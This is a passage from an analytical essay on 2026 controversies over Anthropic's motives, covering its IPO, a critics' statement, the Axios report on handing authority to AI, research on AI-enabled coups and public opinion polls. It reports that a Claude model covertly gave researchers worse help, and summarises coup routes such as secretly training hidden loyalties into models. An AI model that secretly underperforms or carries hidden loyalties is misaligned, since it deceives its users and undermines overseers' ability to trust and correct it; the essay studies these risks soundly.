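Many sceptics noticed that the warnings came as both companies were preparing to sell shares. A product said to be powerful enough to threaten humanity sounds valuable. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic promised to pause when it was worth about $4 billion, dropped the promise at $380 billion, and filed to go public at $965 billion, shortly before publishing its June warning. The piece does not claim that the valuation caused the change. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic cannot withstand new competition unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate, which gives it a financial reason to want regulation.

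Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection that holds even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. If the current leaders agreed to slow down, they might well keep their positions. Karpf thinks the industry should not be allowed to police itself. By November Amodei agreed at least in part, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

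Others think talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms. Mint's columnist would rather worry about cybersecurity, privacy and AI's effects on how people think than about an event whose probability nobody knows. The column quotes Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, a software company that is a customer of Anthropic. He doubts the intelligence explosion is as real as Anthropic thinks, because he says bottlenecks will take years to remove.

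Amodei answered in his September essay that Anthropic had always warned about these risks, even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere. He suspected that critics preferred to look for hidden motives because it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious. Strangers have little reason to rely on his word about his friends, but Coxon's resignation and the anonymous signatures are hard to explain as marketing.

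The listing explains some of the companies' conduct better than the rest. Warnings may help sell shares, but product delays usually do not. Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* links to a report that Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026 as fears about safety mounted. An alarm designed to sell shares should not have led to that decision. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading, which was too late to help sell them but also spared it from announcing bad news just before the sale.

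The complaint about present harms is only partly right. Two days before the September essay, Anthropic published a report on people who used Claude for fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks, and the attack on Hugging Face had already happened. Outside testing would help with these dangers as well as more distant ones. But embedded evaluators and limits on self-improvement do little for someone whose privacy AI has already damaged, and the companies' essays that autumn devoted far less space to such people than to superintelligence.

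## The November 2026 charge that Anthropic is amassing power

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and technologists accused the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". A week later, the news site Axios reported that some people inside Anthropic thought humanity should let superintelligent AI make some of its decisions. The argument that followed often conflated three accusations: that Anthropic seeks power for itself, that it would impose its own values through its models, and that it would let AI govern people.

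The accusation that Anthropic wants to rule needs different evidence from the accusation that it wants AI to rule. The two also partly conflict, because the first goal would call for a model that obeys the company and the second for one that can overrule it.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

In the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*, the signatories say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, although it warns that such systems could put power in few hands and slip out of people's control. They accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to a preface, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and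 uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

At least 80 prominent people had signed the statement when it appeared, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The number later passed 1,000, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. CAIS wrote in the newsletter that it had led the statement, but on the day the statement appeared, it had said only that it "joined" the coalition, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Since it was accusing Anthropic of misleading branding, CAIS should have been clearer about its own role.

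The signatories are unusually mixed. They include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates; three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics; and the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed, as did the heads of several groups that campaign for a pause. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, as saying that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

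The signatories' eminence proves little, because a medal in mathematics does not make someone an expert on corporate conduct. Their mix of views is hard to explain as one faction's campaign, but it also means they could not agree on a remedy. Verdon would dislike a law that slowed AI, which is nearly all the pause groups want. Perhaps for this reason, the signatories use their statement to ask people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power but do not say how.

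The claim about racing has the most support, and much of it comes from Anthropic. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company described in its prospectus a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI helped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

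Amodei did not deny the tension. On the day of the listing, he compared AI progress to a car that once went 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and spend the rest of its new capacity on building the model properly. That would still be 50% faster than before. He also promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe and would stay under human control.

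The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping its general promise to pause and explained why. The complaint about lobbying is partly right. CAIS argues that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). This is a fairly good description of the draft bill Anthropic showed to Congress in the autumn, but not of Amodei's proposal, twelve days after the statement, to let regulators block a model's training.

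### Why some critics did not sign

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, told Gizmodo that he found the text too strong. Hendrycks told the same site that some organisations agreed in private but did not sign for fear of damaging relationships or losing funding. Exame, which relays both remarks, adds that some signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

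Hendrycks named no organisation, and he has an interest in saying that his list understates the agreement, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. CAIS went further in its newsletter, calling Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety work. This is historically wrong, since Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn provided much of the field's money for years, although both also invested in Anthropic.

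The charge may come closer to the truth in future. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, and the company's market value had fallen towards $1 trillion by late November. At that value, their shares would be worth about $200 billion and the pledge about $160 billion. One thousandth of the pledge would be $160 million, which is of the same order as the whole effective altruist movement's giving to AI safety research in 2021. A researcher hoping for a grant could see that signing a statement against the donors would be unwise, even if the founders threatened no one.

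Anthropic has also restricted criticism directly. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the company put concealed clauses in severance agreements that barred departing employees from criticising it, and backed down only after the public criticised OpenAI for the same practice. The post relies on former employees, who dispute a co-founder's claim that the wording was ambiguous.

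Other former allies spoke out anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Beatrice Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Someone could believe this even if they thought Anthropic more careful than its competitors, because if self-improving AI is the danger, the company closest to building it is the most likely to cause the disaster. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

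### Does Anthropic seek power for itself?

Anthropic seeks influence, since its strategy depends on having it. The charge is that it wants more influence than the strategy needs, or that the strategy has become an excuse for seeking power.

The best evidence about motive comes from named people who have worked at Anthropic. In his resignation posts in September, Jacob Coxon wrote that the company's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He said they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves despite the risk. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI at Anthropic, cited both commercial incentives and the belief that competitors were less responsible. He also wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes both men.

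Both men describe people who sincerely think the most important technology in history is safer with them, rather than a plot to take over. This is close to what Hendrycks calls a company convincing itself. Such people would gather power whether or not they enjoyed it, and would find it hard to notice when they had enough.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and signed the statement, thinks good intentions do not reduce the danger. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she calls Anthropic perhaps "the most insidious AI company". In her view, it does the same harm as other AI companies and also persuades its supporters that superintelligence can be safe if people with good values build it, when nobody knows whether that is true.

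Some complaints from other companies concern ordinary market power. In April, Anthropic released a design tool that some saw as a direct competitor to its partner Figma, whose chief executive then said Anthropic had not been "consistently candid", according to the Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*. Large software companies often treat their partners this way, and the dispute has little bearing on superintelligence.

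Anthropic's decision to restrict the model Claude Fable 5 is more revealing. According to The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, researchers discovered that the model was covertly giving them worse help with AI research. After they complained, Anthropic made the restriction public but kept it. The company has a safety reason to limit such help, given what it says about recursive self-improvement, but it continued to use Claude for AI research itself. A private company was deciding, at first secretly, which experts could use its best tool to study the technology. The magazine, which opposes Anthropic's policies on open-weight models, concludes that the company's real motive is control.

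The founders hold a majority of the shareholders' votes, which also supports the accusation. The company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms counts against it, because Amodei offered to help the department replace Claude. The record fits people who are willing to lose money and contracts but are reluctant to let anyone else make the final decision.

### Values in the model, and Tegmark's story

Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, alleged that Anthropic employees, after drinks, talk about overthrowing the US government and taking over the world, and that they use the phrase "alignment without control". Lucas Nolan reports the remark in *MIT Professor*, along with Tegmark's warning that Anthropic's systems could impose the values of effective altruism in place of democratic decisions, with an Anthropic "machine-god" running the Earth.

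Tegmark's account of what people say over drinks is uncorroborated. He is not a neutral witness, because he signed the statement and his institute condemned Anthropic on the same day. The headline's claim that staff talk "openly" goes further than his account supports. The phrase he quotes also has a milder meaning. Some researchers hope for an AI that behaves well because it has good values, rather than only because people can restrain it, and people could discuss that hope without planning to seize power.

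The worry behind the story applies even if the story is wrong. A company that trains a model must decide how the model should answer questions about abortion, war or religion, and if the model is popular, those decisions shape the answers that millions of people get. Anthropic sets out many of its decisions in a published document it calls Claude's constitution. In the January 2026 version, the company asks Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions and to respect the variety of people's values. That would prevent crude propaganda, but someone still has to decide which questions count as contested.

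Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project once convened about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to Claude's principles. The newsletter Obsolete, written by a critic of the industry, calls such exercises "little more than dressed up 'market research'" because the company decides whether to use the answers. In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution, but he would not involve them today because legislation is so slow.

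### The Axios report and Amodei's reply

On 25 November Axios reported that executives at rival companies were pushing back against a view it described as common inside Anthropic. According to a summary in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, Axios's unnamed sources said some employees associated with Amodei believed humans "will and should safely hand over authority" to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed the description, and a spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

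Axios also quoted an internal slide, several years old, that had come to light in litigation. It presented the slide's words "utopia ruled by god in a box" as the company's idea of a better future. Obsolete gives a longer version and attributes it to the co-founder Jared Kaplan. In that version, the words appear in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for 5, 10 or "15 (=infinity!?) years".

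The fuller wording reads like a discussion prompt with a joke in it, so the slide is poor evidence that early staff had decided to bring about benevolent rule by an AI. But people usually joke about ideas their audience already knows, so it is decent evidence that they talked about it.

Amodei replied the same day in a long post that NDTV Profit reproduces. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that it was absurd to suggest he did. Since ancient Greece, he wrote, advocates of autocracy have claimed that autocracies make better or faster decisions than democracies. He doubted this, but thought that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument applied "word for word" to government by AI.

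He then pointed out that his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had described AI as an aid that helps citizens find common ground, which implied that people would still make the decisions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he had opposed AI labs seizing power, and he said this obviously included a lab that seized power and gave it to an AI. He added that if he had wanted AI to govern, he would have said so publicly, as he had with many other unpopular views.

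The heart of his reply was a distinction between governing and doing tasks. An AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a program from start to finish is not running the world. He thought such automation would often be good and would save lives, but he listed four reservations:

- AI that builds its own successors with too little supervision may improve faster than people can control. Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously.
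- Automating whole jobs may disrupt employment so much that it makes sense to slow or stop some uses of AI.
- AI can help with alignment research, but researchers may not be able to trust its work.
- People may simply prefer to do some things themselves, even if AI does them better.

He thought society, governments, companies and individual consumers would each decide some of these questions, and that no single body should settle them all. He accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Critics had cited his remark that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy. He answered that he had risked his company to keep its current models out of such weapons, and that no other AI company had done so.

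Amodei's reply makes his public position clear. It does not contradict everything in the Axios report, which was about his staff, because he did not say whether some of them hold the view he rejects. His argument that he would have admitted such a belief is also a little weak, because few opinions would do more damage to a newly listed company.

The distinction between tasks and government is useful, but an AI can move from doing tasks to governing without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an AI drafts every decision in a public benefits office, and an official has to approve each one. At first she changes one in ten. As the system improves she changes one in a thousand, and after some years she no longer knows enough to find the mistakes. Legally, she still makes the decisions, but in practice the AI does. Each step was the kind of automation that Amodei thinks is often desirable.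 Legislation and military planning could change in the same way, so democratic control requires people who can still understand and reject what the AI proposes.

### What the rivals said

Sam Altman had said earlier in November that he wanted "people to have the agency over the future", and he returned to this theme in his essay at the end of the month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang wanted a technology that gives all people more agency, and thought this would probably require the whole industry to change course.

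Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'* that Wang, in the same post, found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. That forecast is close to the one Axios's sources attributed to Anthropic's staff, and the difference is whether people welcome the outcome. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that belief in a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that people "don't always think it's good".

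Amodei, Altman and Wang therefore say nearly the same thing about who should govern. All three run or help run companies building systems that, by their own accounts, people may be unable to control. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's rivals worried privately that talk of ceding control was making the political backlash worse, so they have a reason to attach the unpopular version of the idea to Anthropic. Amodei's complaint about positioning is probably fair, though he has a commercial interest in making it.

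### How a few people could take power with AI

Research on AI-enabled coups offers a way to test the accusations without guessing at anyone's character. The main account is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought. It starts from the fact that seizing a country takes a great deal of help. Soldiers must obey, officials must keep the state running, and technicians must keep the electricity on. Coups often fail because some of these people refuse, and AI that can do their work removes this protection.

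They describe three routes. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside a lab could secretly train a loyalty into models that the government and army later rely on. If those models help build their successors, the loyalty could be passed on. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else has weaker ones.

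They propose safeguards against each of these routes. Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Outside experts should inspect models for hidden loyalties, and strong security should stop insiders from tampering with them. Several independent bodies should have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no single group has them alone.

On paper, Anthropic has adopted the first safeguard. Its January 2026 constitution forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. As in the research, the reasoning is that Claude should act like one of the many people whose refusal used to stop such attempts. Anthropic also asks Claude to place a very high priority on not undermining human oversight of AI. Claude may object to an instruction and decline to take part, but it may not deceive the people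 responsible for it, sabotage its work or resist correction and retraining.

In the document, Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back, and says it wants to avoid such decisions for now. This supports Amodei's denial, but it leaves open whether AI should govern later, so an employee could expect an eventual handover without contradicting company doctrine.

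In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had listed AI companies among those who might misuse powerful AI to take control, after authoritarian states and democracies, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. He pointed out that these companies control the data centres and the models, know best how to use them, and have daily contact with huge numbers of people. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance was adequate for them, and suggested that they publicly renounce certain acts, such as stockpiling military hardware or using their products for propaganda. Someone secretly planning a takeover would have little reason to draw attention to the possibility.

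### What these documents cannot bind

A model's constitution describes what its makers are trying to train. The training may not fully succeed, and nobody can yet read a model's values directly to check. Even if it does succeed, the protection lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to, because the company can rewrite the constitution, as it rewrote its scaling policy. Anthropic has also said that the constitution covers its general models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. And anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse.

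A Claude that resisted any attempt by Anthropic to remove its scruples would protect the public from the company, but nobody could correct it if its values turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's compromise is that Claude may refuse a task but may not resist retraining. This leaves the final decision with people, who for now work at Anthropic. Critics who fear the company would want the opposite change to this rule from critics who fear the AI, so no wording can satisfy both.

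An essay is even less binding on its author than a constitution is on a model. The other safeguards from the research on coups would have to come from outside the company. Embedded evaluators could look for hidden loyalties in models if they get enough access. The third route, in which a few people keep the best models to themselves, is the hardest to prevent because labs use their newest systems internally, sometimes for months, before anyone else sees them. Holding a model back for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos, widens the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use. Giving selected partners and evaluators access can narrow that gap, but Anthropic chooses the partners.

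### The public was never asked

Some critics think all of this starts too late, because nobody asked the public whether to build such systems at all. The newsletter Obsolete argues that a legitimate democratic process for a technology this consequential "would start with deciding whether to build it in the first place", and that Amodei made that decision for everyone else and offers them at most a say in the details. It asked him whether any country's voters would choose a technology meant to substitute for their labour, or would allow recursive self-improvement in a referendum. Elmore says anyone who tries to build superintelligence without scientific consensus on its safety, and without the public's consent and representation, is evil.

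Amodei came closest to an answer in a CBS interview in September. Asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said he would, "to the right combination of governments". Pressed on whether he would hand over the company, he said he was not sure about handing anything over. He said a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, so he preferred "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments. He expected this to take years.

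His worry about a single government is reasonable, especially after the Pentagon tried to coerce him. But the timing is a serious problem, because he has written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, and joint oversight that takes years to set up would begin after the most important decisions. A company that shared his worry and his timeline could refuse to go beyond some level of capability until a joint oversight body existed, but Anthropic has not promised to do so.

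Defenders can reply that the public almost never votes on a technology before somebody invents it, and that nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet. Elected governments can also ban frontier AI whenever they like. The US government knows about the warnings because the labs keep repeating them, and its president has chosen to race. On this view, the voters' representatives have already made the decision.

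The reply works better for ordinary inventions than for AI. Electricity could kill a careless user, but its developers did not claim that it might kill everyone. An American president also cannot consent for the people of Brazil or Nigeria, who would face the same danger but have no vote in American elections. The argument that others would impose the risk anyway may excuse Anthropic, but it does not mean that the people at risk have consented.

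According to CAIS, Public Citizen and three other advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, arguing that the companies do not understand their systems or know how to control them.

### The counter-charge against the critics

Opponents of regulation accuse the signatories of wanting power too. An article that Dossier ran on the day of the listing, first published by American Greatness, divides the "doomers" into those who think Anthropic should control AI and those who think nobody should build it. It argues that both groups distrust ordinary people and want a central authority to decide for them, and it cites the second group's proposals as evidence. MIRI has drafted an international agreement that would gather AI chips in declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some kinds of research. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI and a signatory,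 has proposed an international consortium that would run the world's only AGI project. Blaze Media's *The laws freaked-out AI founders want won't save us from tech slavery* (2025) made a similar accusation against Anthropic and the effective altruists together.

The accusation is right that a ban needs enforcement. Somebody would have to inspect data centres and punish violators, and a government could turn those powers against its opponents. A single worldwide AGI project would concentrate more power than Anthropic has ever had, and its supporters need to explain who would restrain it.

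But the two kinds of power differ. Campaigners for a ban must persuade legislators, who can refuse to pass the law or repeal it later. The ban would also apply to the campaigners, and they would not own a superintelligence as a result. A lab can train a model without anyone's vote, and if the founders' old beliefs about AGI are right, there may be no way to undo the result.

Dossier's preferred solution is open-source AI, which spreads the technology so widely that nobody can monopolise it. That would weaken all three accusations against Anthropic, since no single company's values or models would dominate. It would also make dangerous abilities available to anyone, and the models could not be recalled. The article says that both factions it describes fiercely oppose open models, but this misdescribes the coalition, whose signatories include Wolf of Hugging Face and the heads of an open-source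 investment fund and an open-AI foundation.

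## Surveys and studies of motives and trust

Most of the people who argued about Anthropic's motives in November 2026 worked for the company, competed with it or campaigned against it. Pollsters and academics have surveyed much larger and more varied groups. Their results show what people believe about the labs, which is only indirect evidence of what the labs' leaders want.

### Distrust of the companies and belief in the danger

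Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 45% of American adults had no trust at all in "the leaders of AI companies", 29% had "not so much" and 3% had a lot. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

People can distrust those who give a warning and still believe it. Since 74% of respondents distrusted the leaders and 73% were concerned about survival, at least 47% (74 + 73 − 100) held both views. They may think the executives are right about the danger but not want them in charge of it.

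CBS News (2026) came closer to asking about motive in a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, which had a margin of error of 2.7 points. It asked, "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" and offered a list of endings. Seventy-eight percent said yes to "give themselves more power". But people could say yes to several endings, and CBS News reports that smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine. At least 28% must therefore have seen both motives. The question was about why companies promote AI, so it doesn't show whether people think the warnings are sincere.

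Professionals in corporate communication disagree about whether AI executives' warnings are sincere. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the warnings "part fundraising" and partly a way for the companies to justify their existence. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives think the concern is genuine. Neither offered evidence from inside a lab.

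Measured belief in the danger also depends on the answers a pollster offers. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 Americans online for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei had called for slower development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. It combines all three groups to say that more than half believed AI could wipe out humanity, but without the "moderate" answers the total is 37%.

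Many people also support what the lab leaders asked for. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters already wanted slower development in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Amodei did not favour a slowdown at that time, so the Reuters/Ipsos poll does not show that the executives persuaded the public.

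### Which companies, and trust to do what

Polls on trust look more consistent than they are because pollsters ask about different groups. Gallup (2025) asked about "businesses", which include banks and supermarkets as well as AI labs. Trust in them to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, according to Semafor. A Pew Research Center survey, described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net trust, which is the share who trust a group minus the share who do not.

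| Source | Date and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | May 2025, 3,007 adults | Businesses' use of AI | 31% trusted them a lot or some |
| The Next Web, on Pew | 2026, 5,119 adults | Companies' management of AI | 59% distrusted them |
| Morning Consult | 2026 | AI companies' use of AI | Net trust of −14 |
| Morning Consult | 2026 | Large technology companies' use of AI | Net trust of −18 |
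| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, adults | Leaders of AI companies | 24% trusted them a lot or some |

Few polls compare the labs with one another. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release, describes one such poll, a May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered voters. When asked which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google was the most trusted company, chosen by 10%. Amodei's net rating was −33, compared with −51 for Altman and −66 for Mark Zuckerberg. Voters also viewed Anthropic negatively on balance.

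Anthropic's reputation for safety had therefore won over few ordinary voters, even after the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February. Amodei's smaller deficit may reflect that reputation, or the fact that fewer people knew who he was. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so it has an interest in telling companies they have a trust problem.

### Who should set the rules

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, wanted more AI regulation, up six points since December 2025. Only 12% wanted less. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) described an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI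 under human control.

Yet Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI. In the survey behind the Veleonis release, 58% favoured more federal regulation but 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. The federal government scored below AI companies in Morning Consult's ranking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI at 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed, against an average of 54%.

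This may explain why Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts, outside government and the industry, to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Anthropic also wants independent evaluators, but its draft bill would let the labs choose and pay them. The poll respondents who want independent standards probably have something stricter in mind.

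Support for restraint depends on how a question presents competition. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% preferred safe development and 23% preferred leading the world in AI. But most respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Someone who wants both safety and a lead over China can truthfully give either answer. Campaigners for a ban and campaigners for a race can each cite a poll that supports them, but neither can cite one in which most people trust the companies to regulate themselves.

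### How far researchers share the labs' fears

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The basic version asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. About two-thirds still thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

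Amodei's estimate of 10% or 20% that year was higher than the median researcher's, but a large minority of the field had comparable fears. It is therefore hard to dismiss the fear as something the labs invented to sell products. However, only about 15% of those invited to take the survey replied, and researchers who publish on machine learning are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on civilisation. The answers also predate the AI agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026.

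Researchers who specialise in AI risk are more worried. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. He asked how likely the future was to be "drastically" worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. This outcome is broader than extinction, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 5%. People also choose this work because they are worried, so a survey of them will find high estimates whether or not those estimates are right.

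Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of Bostrom's two main theses. The least concerned experts knew the fewest of the safety community's concepts. A single survey cannot establish whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to learn them.

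People who fear an AI catastrophe do not all agree that they should help build AI. In 2022 the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which has close ties to effective altruism, asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent such a catastrophe should take jobs that also advance AI's capabilities. About half replied, all anonymously. Some thought such jobs useful for influence and experience, while others thought they did direct harm. The sample is tiny and 80,000 Hours chose it, but it does show that people who took the danger seriously disagreed about the labs' central strategic claim.

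### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind AGI

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the effort to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an optimistic early form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world, and modern cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. Longtermists give great moral weight to people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres's explanation does not depend on whether anyone is lying.

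Gebru and Torres begin their argument with eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Some of its supporters, such as the biologist Julian Huxley, helped found transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres think ideas about ranking people by intelligence passed from eugenics to transhumanism. They then trace people, money and ideas from transhumanism into the organisations that discussed superintelligence, and from there into the labs. Believers think this technology could bring utopia or extinction, so those who fear it have a reason to build it first. Gebru and Torres would prefer systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test, to a machine meant to do everything.

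This account explains fairly well why people who thought AGI might kill everyone founded companies to build it. The main objection is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. A warning about uncontrollable machines could be correct even if some early transhumanists held repugnant views. The acronym also groups people who want opposite things, from those who would ban superintelligence to those who would build it as fast as possible. Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey probably belong to none of the seven movements, though many assign a substantial probability to catastrophe.

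Another reply is that AI safety is much wider than the ideology. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a classifier fail, and many others dealt with deliberate attacks on models or with monitoring them, all ordinary engineering problems. But the search terms included "robust", which makes such papers easy to find, and the review left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. The review shows that people can work on safety without the ideology, but it is little evidence about the founders of the labs.

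### Extinction and present harms

Many critics believe that talk of extinction helps AI companies by drawing attention away from harms their products already cause. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then rated their concern about different dangers.

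Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms such as bias. In every condition, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. The Quinnipiac poll fits this result, since 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

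The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that hearing about one danger distracts people from the other. However, reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage. Members of the public also do not decide how to spend research budgets or what a legislature debates. A senator with time for one AI bill may have to choose between dangers, even if voters worry about both.

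*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined research priorities by using language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

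The definitions partly explain the gap between 11% and 78%. Each paper could belong to only one field, and ethics meant research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, so a safety paper that focused on discrimination would probably have counted as ethics. Safety's larger share also does not prove that it took anything from ethics, because the number of papers nearly tripled over the period.

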